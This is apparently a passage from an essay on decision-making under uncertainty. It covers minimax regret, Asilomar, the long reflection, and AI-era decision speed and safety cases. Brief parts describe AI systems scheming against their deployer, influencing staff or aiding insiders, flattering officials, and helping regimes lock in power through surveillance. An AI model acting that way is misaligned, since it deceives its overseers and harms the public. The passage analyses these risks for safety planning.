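Savage's own rule, known as minimax regret, was to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a government can build a technology now, proceed in stages or ban it, and doesn't know whether the technology is benign, dangerous or ineffective. The table gives each payoff, with the regret in parentheses.

| | Benign | Dangerous | Ineffective | Largest regret |
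|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 (0) | −200 (200) | 10 (0) | 200 |
| Proceed in stages | 80 (20) | −20 (20) | 5 (5) | 20 |
| Ban | 0 (100) | 0 (0) | 0 (10) | 100 |

Regret includes missed benefits. If the technology is benign, for example, the ban gives up the 100 that building now would have earned. Proceeding in stages has by far the smallest maximum regret, so the rule selects it. A government that looked only at the worst payoff would choose the ban, because a ban can't lose anything.

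The choice of stages didn't require anyone to agree on a probability, but it would often be the best choice even if probabilities were used. If the government could rule out the ineffective case, stages would have the highest expected value whenever the chance of danger was between 10% and 80%. People whose estimates differ within that range can therefore agree on the policy. With these payoffs, however, someone who put the chance of danger at 0.12%, as the median sceptic did for an AI catastrophe, would still prefer to build now.

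### What the table leaves out

The payoff of −20 for proceeding in stages holds only if the people in charge notice the danger and stop. If they do so half the time and otherwise lose the full 200, the average loss is 110, which is worse than the ban's largest regret of 100. Proceeding in stages remains the best choice only if the chance of stopping in time is at least 56%. Lempert and colleagues warn that politicians sometimes pretend to be flexible to put off a hard choice or leave it to someone else.

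The list of futures may also be incomplete. Suppose an adviser points out that even the smallest trial might release something nobody could contain, so that building now and proceeding in stages would each lose 500. The largest regret of stages is now 500, while the ban's is still 100, so the government should choose the ban. Another adviser might instead point to a coming disaster that only the finished technology could prevent. If building now would be worth 300 in that future, stages 50 and a ban nothing, the largest regrets are 200 for building now, 250 for stages and 300 for a ban, so the government should build now.

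Neither adviser said how likely the new future was, and the rule doesn't take likelihood into account. Savage knew that minimax regret could be far too sensitive to unlikely disasters. He also thought that it could be undemocratic in a group, since a view counts the same however few people hold it, and that members could manipulate the result by misreporting their beliefs.

Leaving out an option can affect the choice as much as leaving out a possible future. If someone proposes a crash programme worth 300 if the technology is benign, −400 if it is dangerous and 10 if it is ineffective, its largest regret is 400, so the government should reject it. But the proposal raises the best possible result in the benign case from 100 to 300. The staged plan's largest regret then rises to 220, while that of building now stays at 200. The government therefore switches from the staged plan to building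 now because of an option that it rejects. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this feature of the rule in 1954.

Lempert and colleagues avoid some of these problems by looking for choices with small regrets over a wide range of futures, instead of judging choices by the single worst case. They also say that leaving out an important scenario is a worse mistake than including an impossible one, because analysts can examine any scenario that turns out to matter and remove it if it is implausible. That is good practice for people whose worldview is incomplete. But when the result depends on one scenario, it also depends on the judgement that the scenario is plausible, and people make that judgement with their present worldview.

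### Asilomar

In 1975 biologists chose to proceed in stages with recombinant DNA, which they had recently learned to make by splicing DNA from one species into another. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the pause.

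Participants at the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Ordinary good practice was enough for the safest experiments. Riskier ones needed special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. A few, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, had to wait. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), by Berg and his fellow organisers, called for the strictest protection at the start, with changes as methods improved and people learned more about the risks. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules along these lines in 1976 and began to relax them within three years, because experiments and experience had revealed no special danger.

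The decision was good given what people could know at the time. It caused some delay and left open the option of stricter rules. The harmless outcome doesn't show that the precautions would have worked against a dangerous organism, since they never had to contain one.

Critics attacked the decision from opposite sides. James Watson, who had signed the letter asking for the pause, came to think it had been a mistake that held up useful research over imaginary dangers. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the plan was irreversible, writing in a 1976 letter to *Science* that "you cannot recall a new form of life." If he was right, even a laboratory trial could have done irreversible harm, as in the future where the smallest trial loses 500. The organisers' answer to this danger was to use weakened bacteria, a safeguard that depended on what biologists then understood about how bacteria survive.

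Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists were making public policy by imposing and lifting the pause on their own. The organisers had also excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes from the discussion. That made agreement easier, but the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to use the new methods in weapons. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that Asilomar is a poor model because experts narrowed the question to the risks they knew how to manage before anyone else could speak.

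An episode in Cambridge, Massachusetts suggests that wider participation was practical. In 1976 the city suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied the matter. The panel heard scientists on both sides and recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards.

Asilomar may be hard to copy in other fields. Most of the researchers worked at universities and depended on public money, so a funding agency could enforce the rules. Berg warned in *Nature* in 2008 that this approach comes too late once company scientists dominate a field. A government could perhaps use the approach for small outdoor tests of stratospheric spraying, but not for a full programme that would be dangerous to stop.

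### The long reflection

Some philosophers would apply the same caution to humanity's whole future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that people first reduce existential risk to a low level, then spend a long period working out what is valuable before they do anything irreversible on a grand scale, such as settling other galaxies. Ord calls this period the long reflection. Most people could get on with ordinary life during it.

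The long reflection is meant to correct mistakes about value, which no amount of climate data or engineering can do. Its supporters disagree about how long it should last. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposals that range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. As in *Astronomical Waste*, the loss from delay would be small compared with the value of a very long future.

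Hanson calls a long reflection a spectacularly bad idea. An obvious difficulty is that somebody has to stop everyone else from acting in the meantime. Suppose each of 1,000 groups has a one in 100,000 chance of launching an irreversible project in any year. The chance that none of them does so is about 37% over a century and about one in 22,000 over a thousand years. A reflection that lasted for millennia would therefore need almost perfect enforcement, probably by an authority that could watch everyone and overrule any country.

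That authority could cause the lock-in it was supposed to prevent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about what very rapid AI progress would demand of governments, describes several ways AI could help a regime last. Human officials change their minds and die, but a regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and replace its workforce with fresh copies. AI could also search vast amounts of surveillance data for dissenters. A government with these tools could declare the reflection over whenever its own view was ahead, or never end it.

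Smaller irreversible changes are also hard to avoid. Languages disappear, and children grow up with different values from their parents. After a thousand years, the people who finished the reflection might care about very different things from the people who began it. Preventing such changes would need even more control, but permitting them could let values drift instead of improving. Someone who doesn't mind her descendants having different values will see much less reason to delay.

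Finally, the participants may not come to agree. Sharing evidence gives people no reason to agree about how to weigh suffering against happiness. If they are still divided after ten thousand years, they will have to bargain, vote or fight, as they could have done at the start. A supporter can answer that they would be bargaining with better information and less confusion. That is a smaller benefit than discovering what is valuable, but it may be worth some delay.

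In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill accepts that a society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Lempert and colleagues give the familiar example of democracies, which can correct their mistakes only if their constitutions stop today's majority from silencing critics or ignoring elections. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a much narrower pause than Ord's, an international agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System for now. This would need far less control than Ord's pause because it would ban only one kind of act, which seems fairly easy to detect. However, it would not block any other route to lock-in.

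### When decisions come faster than understanding

A long reflection assumes that humanity can gain the time it needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the opposite possibility, that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Its main argument is that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people, so research would speed up enormously once the two amounts are similar.

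To show what this would do to decisions, the paper imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed they would have taken a very different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

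People and institutions wouldn't speed up as much as the technology. American regulators held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. In a world moving ten times as fast, the same delay would be like waiting ten months. A policy that relies on noticing problems and correcting them could then fail even if everyone involved was competent and honest.

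This forecast is part of a worldview that some, including Narayanan and Kapoor, reject. But preparing for rapid change could be a robust policy if the preparations are cheap and would be useful even if rapid change doesn't come. Training civil servants to use AI probably meets that test, but slowing AI development may not.

AI could also help people understand their choices faster. An assistant that had read both the minister's files could have connected them for her. The paper expresses hope for AI systems that check claims and arguments, forecast the effects of policies and help with difficult ethical questions. As early evidence, it cites an experiment in which short conversations with the language model GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months.

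The same ability could spread false beliefs, since a persuasive system can argue for either side. People might respond by distrusting all arguments from AI, including good ones. They could then miss new crucial considerations that AI systems discover, which the paper describes as perhaps the biggest risk of this kind. An adviser could also flatter officials by confirming what they already think, making them more confident in their worldview without making it more accurate.

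One proposed remedy is to establish trust in AI systems on questions with checkable answers, in the hope that people can then rely on them for harder ones. The persuasion tournament is a reason for caution, because participants' accuracy on near-term questions didn't show whose views about existential risk to trust. Ministries that all used the same system would also share its errors.

The paper accepts that if AI will soon be much better at solving problems, some work can be left to it, such as the search for new drugs now done by hand. It argues against waiting when a problem will arrive before the AI that could solve it, or when a chance to act will disappear. For example, two rival countries might now promise to share power whichever of them develops superintelligence first, since each would rather be sure of 20% of the world's resources than have a 20% chance of everything. This agreement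 is easier to reach while neither knows who will win. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that promise, so waiting until they know more would destroy the opportunity.

### Testing what a decision-maker understands

A decision can reflect better understanding only if the person making it has that understanding. Developers of dangerous systems often write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing one used to be a sign that somebody understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this is changing, because companies work under time pressure and AI can now produce coherent documents that no human really understands.

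They propose two additions. One, an "Understanding Basis," explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. Its writers check that the argument is coherent and supported by evidence, that its simplifications are true enough for the purpose, and that it fits with knowledge from other fields. They also look for arguments that seem coherent only because they omit awkward facts.

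In a "Personal Understanding Statement", the person responsible has to show that she understands the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and why she is considering this decision rather than another. She should be able to explain each of these, reason about it, predict how changes would affect it, challenge it and say how it could be revised. She also lists what she doesn't understand. If the decision depends on one of those gaps, she must close it, justify relying on someone who does understand, or postpone the decision.

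This is well suited to a fragmented worldview. If the minister had had to predict how a different budget would affect the spraying programme, she would probably have connected her two files. Requiring such predictions should also expose some faulty safety arguments before anyone relies on their risk estimates.

A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks on an imaginary robot company whose chief executive wanted to use an AI system, Gemini 2.5, to write software. They began with Google DeepMind's argument that the model couldn't cause severe harm within Google by scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). When they applied the argument to a different company, they found objections they couldn't answer. So they limited the system to writing product code and added controls. They also changed the company's immediate decision to whether it should pay for more safeguards and evidence, and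 left the question of deployment for later.

Comparing their argument with a report on human employees who betray their employers also revealed dangers they had missed. For example, the AI might influence staff or help a malicious employee get access to data. This is modest evidence that looking at another field can fill gaps in a worldview, though nobody can list the gaps the comparison missed.

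The trial involved no real company or system, and the method's developer helped run it. The team designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them, so it is unknown whether an executive who passed would decide better than one who failed. An ideologue might explain her worldview brilliantly, and only the requirements to challenge and revise it would identify her.

Barrett and colleagues are also unsure how much a decision-maker should have to understand personally. A chief executive may rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If each has a 90% chance of being right to trust the next, and these chances are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 73%. Barrett and colleagues suggest that finding out that nobody can understand a very advanced system may itself be useful. A company that took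 this seriously would have to accept "we don't understand it well enough" as a reason not to deploy, even if its competitors went ahead.
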